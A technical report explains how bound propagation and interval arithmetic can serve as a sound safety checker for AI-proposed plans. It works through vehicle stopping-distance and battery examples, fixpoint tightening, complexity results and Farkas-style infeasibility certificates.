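# Checking AI plans against hard safety constraints by bound propagation

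## What the check is given and what it can answer

Bound propagation is a method of calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. It takes lower and upper bounds on some quantities and uses the formulas that connect them to other quantities to calculate bounds on those too. Numerical analysts, schedulers and designers of optimisation software use it under names such as bounds tightening, domain filtering and range reduction. It can also serve as a safety check on an AI system. The system proposes an action or a plan, and a separate program, the checker, calculates whether the proposal could break a condition that must always hold.

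Checking a range covers every speed between its ends with roughly the computation of two test runs, while a single test run shows only what happens at one speed, with one delay, on one road surface. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally for proofs over tests. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, may miss a serious one, so a clean test record doesn't guarantee safety. However, the computed ranges are sometimes too wide to show whether a plan meets the constraint, and the checker then has no answer.

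### The inputs

The checker needs a plan, a description of what the world may do, a model that computes consequences, and the constraints.

A plan fixes some choices, such as which loading bay a vehicle drives to, and leaves others to be made later within some range, such as its speed or departure time. *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (Rossi, Venable and Yorke-Smith, 2011) describes a real case, NASA's Remote Agent, an AI system that planned and executed activities on board a spacecraft. Its goals specified time windows for photographing asteroids, and it had to cope with events whose timing it did not control.

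Such events, along with sensor errors, friction and anything else outside the planner's control, enter the check as ranges too. Together, the ranges form a box, a set of values defined by a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A box holds no probabilities, so a value at the edge counts as much as one in the middle. It also cannot record that two quantities vary together. If vehicles in a warehouse always slow down on wet floors, the box still contains the combination of full speed and a wet floor. These extra combinations may prevent the checker from reaching a verdict, but they will not make a verdict wrong.

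The model is the set of formulas for calculating consequences from choices and circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues call it the world model, and they ask that it cover every potential future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. An over-approximation is a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that nobody can infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that are open to formal analysis as well as predictive. Bound propagation requires the formulas themselves, so a simulator that only returns an outcome for each input is not enough.

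Finally, the check is given the hard constraints, which are conditions that every permitted outcome must meet and that cannot be traded against other goals. Rossi and colleagues contrast these with soft constraints, which give each outcome a degree of preference, for instance between 0 and 1, so that a planner can look for the best compromise. Remote Agent had only hard constraints on time. A hard constraint can be written as g(u, w) ≤ 0, where u is the choices, w is the uncertain quantities, and g(u, w) is a number that is positive exactly when the outcome breaks the constraint.

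### One method, two questions

When the planner has fixed all the choices, the checker has to determine whether every outcome complies. It cannot go through the outcomes one at a time, so it assumes a violation, g(u, w) > 0, adds this assumption to the formulas of the model, and tries to show that no values in the box satisfy them all together. If it succeeds, the set of constraints is infeasible, which means that no outcome is a violation and the plan is safe. Often the upper bound on g is enough to show this, because g cannot be positive anywhere in the box if that bound is zero or less. With several hard constraints, the checker repeats this for each one, because breaking any of them is a violation.

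When some choices in a plan are still open, the planner may also need to check whether the plan can still be completed safely. To test this, the checker assumes that all the constraints hold and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, no completion is safe, and the planner can drop the plan at once. A safe completion may or may not exist when the checker finds no contradiction.

Optimisation software has long used the same two tests to simplify a problem before solving it. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (Puranik and Sahinidis, 2017) describes both. If the largest value that an expression can take is below its limit, the constraint is redundant and the solver can delete it. If the smallest value is above the limit, the whole problem is infeasible. In plan checking, a redundant constraint is one that the plan cannot break.

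A checker built this way can give three answers, which Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) define exactly in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*. Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on behaviour over time, such as a rule that a building may leave its temperature range only for a limited period. Each requirement has a margin, a number that is zero or positive when the behaviour satisfies the requirement and negative when it does not. Baird and colleagues compute an interval for the margin. The answer is "true" if the whole interval is zero or above, "false" if the whole interval is below zero, and "undefined" otherwise, which this report calls "undecided". "False" means that every outcome in the box breaks the requirement, whereas a cautious operator would reject a plan if even one outcome did.

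### Interval arithmetic

The computation behind these answers replaces each arithmetic operation by a rule for intervals:

- sum: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- difference: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- product: [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd
- quotient: [a, b] / [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0
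- monotone function: f maps [a, b] to [f(a), f(b)] if f is increasing, and to [f(b), f(a)] if f is decreasing

The difference rule pairs opposite ends of the two intervals because x − y is smallest when x is smallest and y is largest. The product rule uses all four products of endpoints because the signs affect which product is smallest and which is largest. For example, [−1, 2] × [3, 5] gives the products −3, −5, 6 and 10, so the resulting interval is [−5, 10]. The check can also handle requirements joined by "and" or "or". In the interval logic of Baird and colleagues, the margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins and the margin of "A or B" is the larger. Minimum and maximum are both monotone, so their bounds can be computed directly from the bounds on the two margins.

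The interval computed by these rules always contains the true value, and everything else depends on this property. We can prove it for each single operation. Suppose a ≤ x ≤ b and c ≤ y ≤ d. Adding the inequalities gives a + c ≤ x + y ≤ b + d, and adding −d ≤ −y ≤ −c to the first gives the difference rule, a − d ≤ x − y ≤ b − c. With y fixed, the product xy is a linear function of x, so its extremes are at x = a or x = b. The values there, ay and by, are linear functions of y, so their extremes are at y = c or y = d. The smallest and largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd therefore bound xy. The quotient x/y is the product of x and 1/y, and 1/y is decreasing on any interval without 0, so it lies between 1/d and 1/c. For an increasing function f, a ≤ x ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b).

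A longer formula is a chain of such operations. By assumption, each input lies within its interval. If an operation's true arguments lie within their intervals, its true result lies within the interval computed for it. Applying this to each operation in turn shows that the final interval contains the true value of the whole formula. The argument doesn't require the quantities to be independent, so it holds even when the same variable appears several times.

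This property is called inclusion. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* (2022) calls it the fundamental theorem of interval computation and credits Ramon Moore with the complete proof. In *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), Daumas, Lester and Muñoz stated the interval rules in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and proved inclusion there for each operation. They did this because a safety proof for a NASA system that keeps aircraft apart needed the fact that an aircraft flying at 250 knots and banked at 35 degrees turns by about 3 degrees a second. Proving that by hand took about a page of trigonometry, and the original verification had assumed several such facts without proof. With the interval rules, PVS could prove them automatically.

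Rounding can break inclusion. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, and an upper bound that it rounds down may exclude a real outcome. Interval software therefore rounds outward, lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as Puranik and Sahinidis note. They also mention a simple problem for which major commercial solvers, which do not round outward, return incorrect solutions.

### A vehicle that has to stop

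Consider a warehouse vehicle whose plan includes stopping in front of an obstacle. Its speed v lies between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s. It reacts after 0.3 s and then brakes at a rate a between 2 and 3 m/s². The distance it needs is

d = 0.3v + v²/(2a).

The first term, the distance covered before the brakes act, lies in [0.54, 0.66] m. The square of the speed lies in [3.24, 4.84] and 2a lies in [4, 6], so the braking distance lies in [3.24/6, 4.84/4] = [0.54, 1.21] m. The sum lies in [1.08, 1.87] m.

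If the obstacle is 2.0 m away, the plan is safe, because the vehicle needs at most 1.87 m to stop. If it is 1.0 m away, the plan is unsafe in every case, because even the slowest approach with the best brakes needs 1.08 m. These verdicts hold only for the input ranges. The proof for the 2.0 m limit does not cover an oily floor where the brakes slow the vehicle at only 1.5 m/s², and a vehicle at top speed there needs 2.27 m.

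With the obstacle at 1.5 m, the limit falls inside the range, and in this case the vehicle may hit the obstacle. Stopping distance always rises with speed and falls with braking rate, so the range is exact. Its upper end is the actual stopping distance at 2.2 m/s with braking at 2 m/s², and that distance breaks the constraint.

For a range that is not exact, the same conclusion would be a mistake. The stopping distance has another formula, equal to the first for every v and a:

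d = (v + 0.3a)²/(2a) − 0.045a.

The interval rules give v + 0.3a in [2.4, 3.1], its square in [5.76, 9.61], the quotient in [0.96, 2.41] after outward rounding, and d in [0.82, 2.32]. The vehicle is the same, but the 1.0 m and 2.0 m limits now both fall inside the range for d, even though every outcome exceeds 1.0 m and none exceeds 1.87 m. The range is too wide because a appears more than once, and the rules treat each occurrence as if it could take a different value. A range that straddles a limit therefore doesn't prove that a violation is possible unless the range is exact or someone can point to particular values that produce the violation. Without either, the checker is undecided.

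A checker is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, though it may give none. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict when one exists. Inclusion makes interval checks sound with either formula. With the second formula the check is not complete, because it misses the verdict that exists for 2.0 m. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound.

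The standard remedy for a loose range is splitting, which means dividing a box or a condition into cases and checking each. If the vehicle's braking range is cut at 2.25 and 2.5 m/s², the second formula gives upper bounds of 1.98, 1.84 and 1.81 m on the three pieces. All are below 2.0 m, so the plan is safe. Daumas and colleagues also use splitting to tighten their bounds. The drawback is that the number of boxes doubles with each variable whose range is halved, so halving the ranges of twenty variables makes more than a million boxes.

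### Plans that mix choices with uncertainty

Suppose the planner can now choose any speed from 1.8 to 2.2 m/s, and only the braking rate is uncertain. The box and the computed range of [1.08, 1.87] m stay the same, but the right answer for an obstacle at 1.5 m changes. If the planner picks 1.8 m/s, the stopping distance lies in [1.08, 1.35] m, so the plan is safe at any braking rate in the range. At 2.2 m/s, the best brakes would also stop the vehicle in time, in 1.47 m, but stopping in time would depend on luck. A checker that treats the braking rate as the planner's choice will count that outcome as a safe completion.

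So it matters whether the planner chooses before or after it learns which world it is in. *Mixed constraint satisfaction* (Fargier, Lang and Schiex, 1996) separates the two cases. If the planner will learn nothing more before it must act, it needs one decision that works in every possible world. If it will learn everything first, it only needs each world to have some decision that works there. A small change to the vehicle's task gives an example where the second condition holds but the first fails. The vehicle must now stop at a loading door, after at least 1.25 m and at most 1.5 m. With the weakest brakes 1.8 m/s works (1.35 m), with the strongest 2.2 m/s works (1.47 m), and every braking rate in between also has a speed that works. But no single speed works for all of them, because anything above 1.93 m/s overshoots on the weakest brakes and anything below 1.98 m/s stops short on the strongest.

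Schedules usually fall between these extremes, because the planner learns how long a task took once it has finished. Rossi and colleagues use the established terms for the three situations. A plan is strongly controllable if one fixed schedule works for all durations, weakly controllable if each combination of durations has a schedule that works, and dynamically controllable if the planner can choose each start time based on what it has observed up to then. Rossi and colleagues use these notions instead of plain consistency, which only requires that some set of values satisfies every constraint, because the planner cannot set all of the values.

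Both questions that Fargier and colleagues pose are hard in general. For variables with finitely many values, deciding whether every possible world has a suitable decision is complete for a class of problems above NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can verify quickly. Finding one decision for all worlds belongs to a class similar to the first, but becomes NP-complete when constraints link two variables at a time and the uncertain quantities vary independently of one another, as they do in a box.

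Bound propagation gives sound answers to only parts of these problems. The planner can propose one value for each open choice, and the checker then tests whether all outcomes comply. The planner can also propose a range of values. For speeds from 1.8 to 1.9 m/s, the stopping distance stays below 1.48 m, so with a limit of 1.5 m every speed in that range is safe and a later module can choose any of them. Checking a range proves more than the planner needs, so it will fail more often than checking a single value.

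Refuting a mixed plan works best when the checker is given a bad case in advance. For example, if the obstacle is 1.3 m away and both speed and braking may vary, the range of stopping distances begins at 1.08 m, so the checker cannot refute the plan. If braking is fixed at its worst value, 2 m/s², the range over all speeds begins at 1.35 m, so no speed is safe at that braking rate. Since a plan has to work at that rate too, the planner can discard this one.

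### What "without search" means

Moore developed interval arithmetic for numerical computing in his book *Interval Analysis* (1966). The idea of passing restrictions from one constraint to the next came from artificial intelligence. Goualard and Granvilliers, in *Directional Consistency for Continuous Numerical Constraints*, trace it back to David Waltz, who discarded impossible values one constraint at a time. In their account, Ugo Montanari and Alan Mackworth then arranged constraints in networks, and Ernest Davis extended the approach to continuous quantities using interval arithmetic. In *Constraint Propagation with Interval Labels* (1987), Davis studied networks in which each quantity is labelled with an interval and each constraint can narrow the labels of the quantities it connects. He worked out which kinds of labels and constraints make this inference complete, and how long it takes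 to run.

The alternative in those years was backtracking, which assigns values to variables one at a time and undoes the latest choice when a contradiction appears. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, Mackworth observed that backtracking nearly always thrashes, and he proposed algorithms that remove local inconsistencies before trying to build a complete solution. Most later systems use propagation to prepare for search, but a checker without search stops after propagation.

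This rules out splitting, backtracking, and trying candidate values in the hope of hitting a safe or unsafe one. Evaluating the vehicle's stopping distance at 2.2 m/s and 2 m/s² is not search in this sense, because the formula is monotonic and so the worst corner is known beforehand. Running the check once per constraint is not search either, because the number of runs is fixed.

The checker may also go over the constraints repeatedly, because a bound tightened by one constraint may let another constraint tighten bounds further. It may also use linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. The checker first replaces every nonlinear constraint with a linear relaxation, an easier constraint that every solution of the original also meets. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values that the resulting constraints permit for each variable.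 This takes two linear programs per variable and no division into cases. Linear programming uses all the constraints together, whereas interval rules use one at a time, and it often gives better bounds. It is also slower, and Puranik and Sahinidis report that solvers usually reserve it for the start of a computation or for a subset of the variables. If some variables must be whole numbers, an exact answer generally requires branching, which is a form of search. The checker can still drop the whole-number requirement and accept weaker bounds.

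The checker also loses information by keeping only one interval per variable. For example, the constraint x² ≥ 4 on the range [−3, 3] leaves two pieces, [−3, −2] and [2, 3], but the smallest single interval containing both is the original [−3, 3], so the range doesn't narrow. Storing the pieces separately would avoid this, but Shapiro, Feldman and Dechter point out in *On the Complexity of Interval-Based Constraint Networks* that pieces can multiply as they pass through further constraints, exponentially in the worst case. They say this has led many researchers to keep only the outer bounds and accept algorithms that are sound but incomplete. Their own analysis finds that the growth is only linear for many types of network.

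## Tightening bounds until they stop moving

The interval rules calculate results from inputs, for example a range of stopping distances from ranges of speed and braking rate. A constraint also lets the checker work backwards. If it assumes that the vehicle stops within 1.3 m, it can rule out some speeds and braking rates. This is bound tightening, which shrinks a variable's range without removing any value that could satisfy the constraint. The checker applies the constraints repeatedly until it reaches a fixpoint, where none of them can tighten any bound further.

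The smaller ranges hold only under the checker's starting assumption. If it assumed a violation, the remaining box contains every violating outcome. A narrower friction range then rules out violations at the excluded values, but the floor's friction could still take those values.

### Linear constraints

Take a linear constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ c and one of its variables, xⱼ. The checker sets every other term to the largest value it can have in the box, because this leaves xⱼ with the least to contribute. If those largest values add up to M, every solution must satisfy

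aⱼxⱼ ≥ c − M.

Dividing by aⱼ gives a lower bound on xⱼ if aⱼ is positive and an upper bound if it is negative. For a constraint with ≤, the checker sets the other terms to their smallest values instead. It treats an equation as two inequalities. If xⱼ must be a whole number, the checker rounds a new lower bound up and a new upper bound down.

Suppose a vehicle uses 3 units of energy per minute of driving and 2 per minute of lifting, and its battery holds 60. The plan includes 10 to 30 minutes of driving and 6 to 40 minutes of lifting. Lifting needs at least 12 units, so driving can last at most (60 − 12)/3 = 16 minutes. Driving needs at least 30 units, so lifting can last at most (60 − 30)/2 = 15 minutes. The lower bounds don't change. Puranik and Sahinidis point out that an inequality can move only one of a variable's two bounds. The sign of the variable's coefficient determines which one.

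With a battery of 40 units, the same calculation limits driving to 9.33 minutes, but the plan needs at least 10. The range of driving times is empty, so no version of the plan fits the battery. The checker could also have found this by comparing the plan's minimum energy use, 42 units, with the battery's 40. Sofranac, Gleixner and Pokutta (2021), in *An Algorithm-Independent Measure of Progress for Linear Constraint Propagation*, note that a program can skip this comparison, because tightening an infeasible constraint always empties some range.

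After tightening, the constraint is bounds consistent, which means that for each end of each variable's range, the other variables have values in the box that complete a solution of that constraint. For whole-number variables, the definition has a stricter version, in which the completing values must also be whole numbers, and a weaker one, in which they may be fractions. *The Complexity of Integer Bound Propagation* (Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the difference with 2x + 2y + 3z = 4, where each variable lies in [0, 1]. Under the weaker version, no bound can move. For instance, the upper bound z = 1 stays because x = 1/2 and y = 0 complete a solution. The stricter version would fix all three variables, because the only whole-number solution is x = 1, y = 1, z = 0. Enforcing the stricter version on a linear equation means solving a knapsack problem, which is NP-complete,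 so most solvers use the weaker one.

### Nonlinear formulas

For a nonlinear constraint, the checker represents the formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, each inner node is an operation, and the root is the value the constraint limits. The checker first makes a forward pass from the leaves to the root, using the interval rules to compute an interval for every node. It then intersects the root's interval with the values the constraint permits. Finally, it makes a backward pass from the root to the leaves, inverting each operation to tighten the intervals of the nodes below. For example, if s = p + q, then p must lie in the range of s − q.

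Optimisation researchers call this feasibility-based bound tightening, and constraint programmers call it HC4-revise. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) treats the two as the same algorithm, along with a method Frédéric Messine published in 1997. Earlier solvers broke a formula into single operations, gave each intermediate result its own variable, and tightened the pieces in no particular order. Goualard and Granvilliers show that HC4-revise makes the same small inferences in an order taken from the tree. For 2x = z − y², it makes nine updates.

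For example, the stopping distance from the previous section is d = 0.3v + v²/(2a), with v in [1.8, 2.2] m/s and a in [2, 3] m/s². The checker assumes that d is at most 1.3 m.

1. The forward pass gives the same ranges as before, with a reaction distance of at least 0.54 m and d in [1.08, 1.87].
2. The assumption cuts d to [1.08, 1.30].
3. Going back through the sum, the braking distance is at most 1.30 − 0.54 = 0.76 m.
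4. Going back through the quotient, v² is at most 0.76 × 6 = 4.56, so v is at most 2.14 m/s. Also, 2a is at least 3.24/0.76, so a is at least 2.13 m/s².

The new bound on a is enough to reject the plan. The planner doesn't choose the braking rate, and the backward pass has shown that no speed in the range stops the vehicle in time if the rate is below 2.13 m/s². Previously, the checker could refute this plan only after someone named the bad case, a = 2 m/s², but tightening finds it automatically. The same inference works whenever the checker assumes that all constraints hold and then rules out a possible value of an uncertain quantity, because no choice is safe if that value occurs.

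The new bound on v, 2.14 m/s, is looser than it could be. Even with the best brakes, a vehicle faster than 2.04 m/s needs more than 1.3 m to stop. The bound is loose because v occurs twice in the formula. The backward pass calculated the limit on braking distance using the reaction distance at 1.8 m/s, then applied that limit to faster vehicles. A second forward and backward pass doesn't improve the bound.

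This cannot happen if every variable occurs only once. Goualard and Granvilliers prove that one forward and one backward pass then make each single operation bounds consistent, so repeating the passes would change nothing. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) describes the resulting box as optimal for that constraint. It also describes box consistency, an alternative that handles repeated variables better. The checker replaces all variables but one with their ranges and then narrows the remaining one. With a replaced by [2, 3], the vehicle's constraint requires 0.3v + v²/6 ≤ 1.3, which gives the correct limit of 2.04 m/s.

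Some operations have no usable inverse. For instance, if a product is zero and one factor may be zero, the other factor can be anything. In the algorithm from *On feasibility based bounds tightening* (Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues, 2012), the inverse then returns the whole number line, so the backward pass leaves the range unchanged.

### Several constraints and their fixpoint

Bordeaux and colleagues trace repeated bound tightening on two constraints, x + y = 7 and x + 1 ≥ 2y, with whole numbers x in [0, 5] and y in [0, 10].

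| Constraint used | Inference | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | starting ranges | [0, 5] | [0, 10] |
| x + y = 7 | y ≥ 7 − 5 = 2 | [0, 5] | [2, 10] |
| x + y = 7 | y ≤ 7 − 0 = 7 | [0, 5] | [2, 7] |
| x + 1 ≥ 2y | x ≥ 2·2 − 1 = 3 | [3, 5] | [2, 7] |
| x + 1 ≥ 2y | y ≤ (5 + 1)/2 = 3 | [3, 5] | [2, 3] |
| x + y = 7 | x ≥ 7 − 3 = 4 | [4, 5] | [2, 3] |

Another round changes nothing, so this is the fixpoint. The only whole-number solution is x = 5, y = 2, but the fixpoint still contains values that belong to no solution. For example, x = 4 remains because it can satisfy each constraint separately, x + y = 7 with y = 3 and x + 1 ≥ 2y with y = 2. Tightening can even miss conflicts that a weighted sum of the constraints would reveal, so a non-empty fixpoint doesn't prove that a solution exists.

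The checker would have reached the same box if it had started with x + 1 ≥ 2y. We can see why by treating each tightening rule as a function that takes a box and returns a box. Bordeaux and colleagues require that this function never enlarge the box, never remove a solution of the rule's constraint, and be monotone, which means that a smaller starting box never leads to a larger result.

A box is stable if no rule changes it. If two boxes are stable, so is the smallest box containing both. By monotonicity, a rule applied to this larger box returns a box that still contains both, so it removes nothing. The starting box therefore contains one largest stable box, S. Tightening never cuts into S, because any rule applied to a box containing S returns a box that still contains S. When tightening stops, the current box is stable and contains S, so it must be S, whatever order the rules were applied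 in.

The order affects how long this takes. A program that uses each new bound immediately may need fewer rounds than one that handles all constraints in parallel with the bounds from the previous round. Still, Sofranac and colleagues found that a parallel program on a graphics processor reached the fixpoint about 4.9 times faster on average than a sequential one. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. On 72 of 932 test problems, their two programs ended at different boxes, which they attribute to numerical difficulties and other problems.

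Stopping before the fixpoint is sound because no step removes a solution. Every intermediate box contains all the solutions in the original box, so an empty range proves infeasibility no matter when it appears. If the checker stops early, it keeps some values it could have removed, and it may be undecided when a longer run would have given a verdict.

Solvers regularly use this. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (Bestuzheva, Besançon and colleagues, 2021) describes how the solver SCIP tightens nonlinear constraints. In the backward pass, SCIP usually accepts a new bound only if it improves on the old one by at least 5%, changes sign or fixes the variable. SCIP also guards against rounding errors. If a newly computed range misses the old one by less than 10⁻⁹, SCIP sets the variable to the nearest old bound instead of declaring the problem infeasible. This is the cautious choice for a checker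 that treats infeasibility as proof of safety.

Belotti and colleagues warn that a stopping rule of this kind could miss a large improvement that comes just after a small one. To see how often this happens, Sofranac and colleagues measured progress over time on problems from MIPLIB 2017, a standard test collection. With the sequential program, progress sped up at some point on only 48 problems, and only one of those showed a marked acceleration after a near standstill. An optimisation solver continues with search after it stops tightening, but a checker without search does not, so even a rare miss can keep it from reaching a verdict.

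### Slow and endless tightening

Bordeaux and colleagues give a simple example of slow tightening. Two whole numbers x and y lie in [0, 10⁸], and the constraints are x < y and y < x. In a plan, x and y could be the start times of two tasks that must each begin before the other.

The constraint x < y lowers the upper bound of x to 10⁸ − 1 and raises the lower bound of y to 1. The constraint y < x then lowers the upper bound of y to 10⁸ − 2 and raises the lower bound of x to 2. No later step moves a bound by more than two, so it takes about 10⁸ steps to empty a range, which is when the checker can report the contradiction. A stopping rule like SCIP's would end the process long before that, leaving the checker without an answer even though the two constraints plainly contradict each other.

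A computer that performs a hundred million steps per second would finish in about a second. But the number of steps grows with the width of the range, and each extra binary digit in the bounds doubles that range. Writing 10⁸ takes only 27 binary digits. With 64-bit times, the same computer would need more than 5,000 years.

The process does end when the variables are whole numbers. Each round except the last must move some bound by at least one unit, so with n variables and at most d values for each, there are at most about nd rounds. For p tightening rules, Bordeaux and colleagues give a limit on rule applications proportional to n·p·d.

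When variables are real numbers, tightening may never finish. Belotti and colleagues give a family of examples that includes the constraints x = 0.9y and y = 0.9x, with both variables in [0, 1]. The only solution is x = y = 0. The first constraint lowers the upper bound of x to 0.9, the second lowers that of y to 0.81, then the first lowers that of x to 0.729, and so on. After k rounds, the upper bounds are 0.9^(2k − 1) for x and 0.9^(2k) for y, which approach zero but never reach it.

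The safety margin determines whether this prevents a verdict. Suppose the checker must prove that x never exceeds 0.001. It assumes a violation, so x starts in [0.001, 1]. The upper bounds fall, and the lower bounds now rise because y = x/0.9 and x = y/0.9. The ranges become empty in round 17, which proves the claim. If the checker must prove that x never exceeds 0, it assumes x > 0. The upper bound stays positive in every round, so the checker never finds a contradiction, even though the claim is true.

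A tolerance makes the process stop, but it doesn't usefully limit the running time. Belotti and colleagues show that for any tolerance and any number of rounds, some set of constraints needs more rounds than that before progress falls below the tolerance. They also cite earlier work showing that slow convergence requires a cycle among the constraints, so that a change in one variable can affect that variable again through others. Both examples have such a cycle, but many sets of constraints with cycles don't converge slowly.

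### Computing the fixpoint directly

For whole numbers, probably no algorithm can find the fixpoint quickly in every case, whether it goes round the constraints or works some other way. Bordeaux and colleagues prove that, under the linear rule with rounding, deciding whether a set of constraints has a non-empty fixpoint is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this question would therefore give one for every problem in NP. The question remains NP-complete when each constraint has only two variables.

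The proof uses constraints of the form ax − by ≥ c, where a and b are positive. To tighten x, the checker sets y to its lower bound, which restricts x least. At a fixpoint, the lower bounds of x and y must therefore satisfy the constraint together. To tighten y, the checker sets x to its upper bound, so the upper bounds must also satisfy the constraint. Setting every variable to its upper bound then solves all the constraints. Conversely, any solution is a box of width zero that no rule can shrink. A non-empty fixpoint therefore exists exactly when the constraints have a whole-number solution, and Lagarias proved in 1985 that deciding whether they do is NP-complete.

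For constraints of this form, tightening is a complete test because it empties the box whenever there is no solution. The theorem shows that the checker is therefore solving a problem as hard as those people normally solve by search, even though it never divides the problem into cases.

Even a tiny problem can be hard if one of its constraints contains a square. Bordeaux and colleagues show that the question is NP-complete for three variables and two constraints, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = c and x₁ = x₃². The number of variables is fixed, so the difficulty comes entirely from the size of the numbers.

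In the linear case the difficulty comes from rounding. Without rounding, the conditions for a fixpoint are linear inequalities in the lower and upper bounds, and linear programming can solve them in polynomial time. If every coefficient is 1, 0 or −1 and the starting bounds are whole numbers, the rule only adds and subtracts whole numbers, so it never rounds. Bordeaux and colleagues prove that linear programming then answers the question for whole numbers too. For example, with x < y and y < x, the upper bounds X and Y at a fixpoint would have to satisfy X ≤ Y − 1 and Y ≤ X − 1, so X ≤ X − 2, which is impossible. A linear program detects this without counting down from 10⁸.

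Belotti and colleagues use the same idea to compute the limit for real variables under linear constraints. The unknowns in their linear program are the lower and upper bounds of each variable. The program maximises the total width of the ranges, while requiring that the bounds lie within the starting box and that no tightening rule can move them. It finds the largest stable box, because that box contains all the others and is therefore the widest. For x = 0.9y and y = 0.9x, the upper bounds X and Y must satisfy X ≤ 0.9Y and Y ≤ 0.9X. Together these give X ≤ 0.81X, so X is zero, and the program returns the limit that repeated tightening never reaches.

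If the linear program has no solution, neither do the original constraints, so the checker can rely on that result. Belotti and colleagues guarantee the exact limit only when it is non-empty, because in one experiment repeated tightening emptied a range while the linear program still had a solution. For nonlinear constraints, they apply the program to a linear relaxation, so it gives the limit for the relaxation, not the original formulas.

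Repeated tightening is sometimes faster than solving the linear program. An earlier paper by the same group, *Feasibility-based bounds tightening via fixed points* (Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues, 2010), compares the two methods on the linear constraints of 172 optimisation problems. Repeated tightening took 394 seconds in total and the linear programs took 9, not counting the time to set them up, but repeated tightening was faster on 43% of the problems. Twelve problems accounted for most of the difference in total time. Nine of these were large and needed fewer than five rounds, while the other three showed clear signs of slow convergence, one of them taking 321 rounds. Sofranac and colleagues consider repeated tightening with a stopping rule the most effective choice in most cases, even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

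A check can therefore be slow even if it avoids search. A checker that has to return a result before a vehicle moves also needs a limit on the number of steps, and it must return "undecided" when it reaches that limit. If the constraints are linear and contain cycles, it can use the linear program instead of waiting for the bounds to stop moving.

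## Infeasibility proofs and how they are checked

When tightening empties a range, the checker has proved that the constraints are infeasible. It can record the proof as a list of steps, each giving a new bound, the constraint that produced it and the earlier bounds it used. For the vehicle with a battery of 40 units, where d is the driving time and l the lifting time in minutes, the list has two lines:

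1. 3d + 2l ≤ 40 and l ≥ 6, so d ≤ 28/3.
2. The plan requires d ≥ 10, which contradicts line 1.

This list is a certificate, which is data that a simple program can use to confirm a verdict without repeating the work that found it. The program recomputes each line from the earlier ones and rejects the list if any line doesn't follow. The check doesn't depend on how the solver chose its steps, and if a bug in the solver produces a faulty step, the program rejects the certificate instead of confirming a wrong verdict.

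Each of these steps is a weighted sum of inequalities. For example, one third of the energy constraint plus two thirds of −l ≤ −6 gives d ≤ 28/3. The whole proof can therefore be written as one sum. Adding the energy constraint once, −l ≤ −6 twice and −d ≤ −10 three times cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ −2. Any proof by tightening linear constraints on real numbers can be reduced to a single sum in this way, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

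### A conflict that tightening misses

Suppose three vehicles carry x, y and z tonnes of cargo, each between 0 and 1. Any two of them may meet on a bridge that can bear 1 tonne of cargo, and the plan has to deliver at least 1.6 tonnes:

x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1, x + y + z ≥ 1.6.

Tightening doesn't change any of the bounds. The first constraint limits x to 1 − 0 = 1, which is already its upper bound, and the last requires x ≥ 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, which is weaker than x ≥ 0. The same holds for every other variable and constraint. But adding the bridge constraints and dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, and combining this with the last constraint gives 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false. Tightening misses this conflict because it uses one constraint at a time and carries only the variables' ranges from one constraint to the next.

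Farkas' lemma, which Julius Farkas published in 1902, guarantees that such weights exist for every conflict of this kind. Write all the constraints, including the bounds of the box, as Ax ≤ b, with one row of A for each constraint. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

- some vector of real numbers x satisfies Ax ≤ b;
- some vector of weights λ ≥ 0 satisfies λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

In the example, the weights are 1/2 for each bridge constraint, 1 for the delivery and 0 for the bounds. The two statements cannot both be true, because that would give 0 = λᵀAx ≤ λᵀb < 0. The harder part of the lemma is that one of them is always true, so every infeasible set of linear constraints on real numbers has a proof of this form.

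Linear programming finds the weights without splitting. It can minimise λᵀb subject to λᵀA = 0, λ ≥ 0 and the weights adding up to 1, and a negative minimum proves infeasibility. In practice, a solver usually produces the weights as a by-product of finding a linear program infeasible. A checker then multiplies each constraint by its weight and adds up the results, which takes one pass over the coefficients.

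The proof can also be far shorter than a list of tightening steps. Tightening took about 10⁸ steps to refute x < y and y < x. Adding the same two constraints, written as x − y ≤ −1 and y − x ≤ −1, gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −2, which is known in scheduling as a negative cycle.

Slightly wrong weights are acceptable if the checker calculates exactly, because any non-negative weights produce a valid inequality. If the solver returns 0.49 instead of 0.5 for x + y ≤ 1, the sum in the bridge example is −0.01x − 0.01y ≤ −0.11. The variables no longer cancel, but the left side is at least −0.02 in the box, so the contradiction remains. Witzig, Berthold and Heinz (2018), in *Experiments with Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, call the combined inequality a proof-constraint. Bound propagation on this single constraint detects a conflict that it could not find by propagating the original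 constraints separately.

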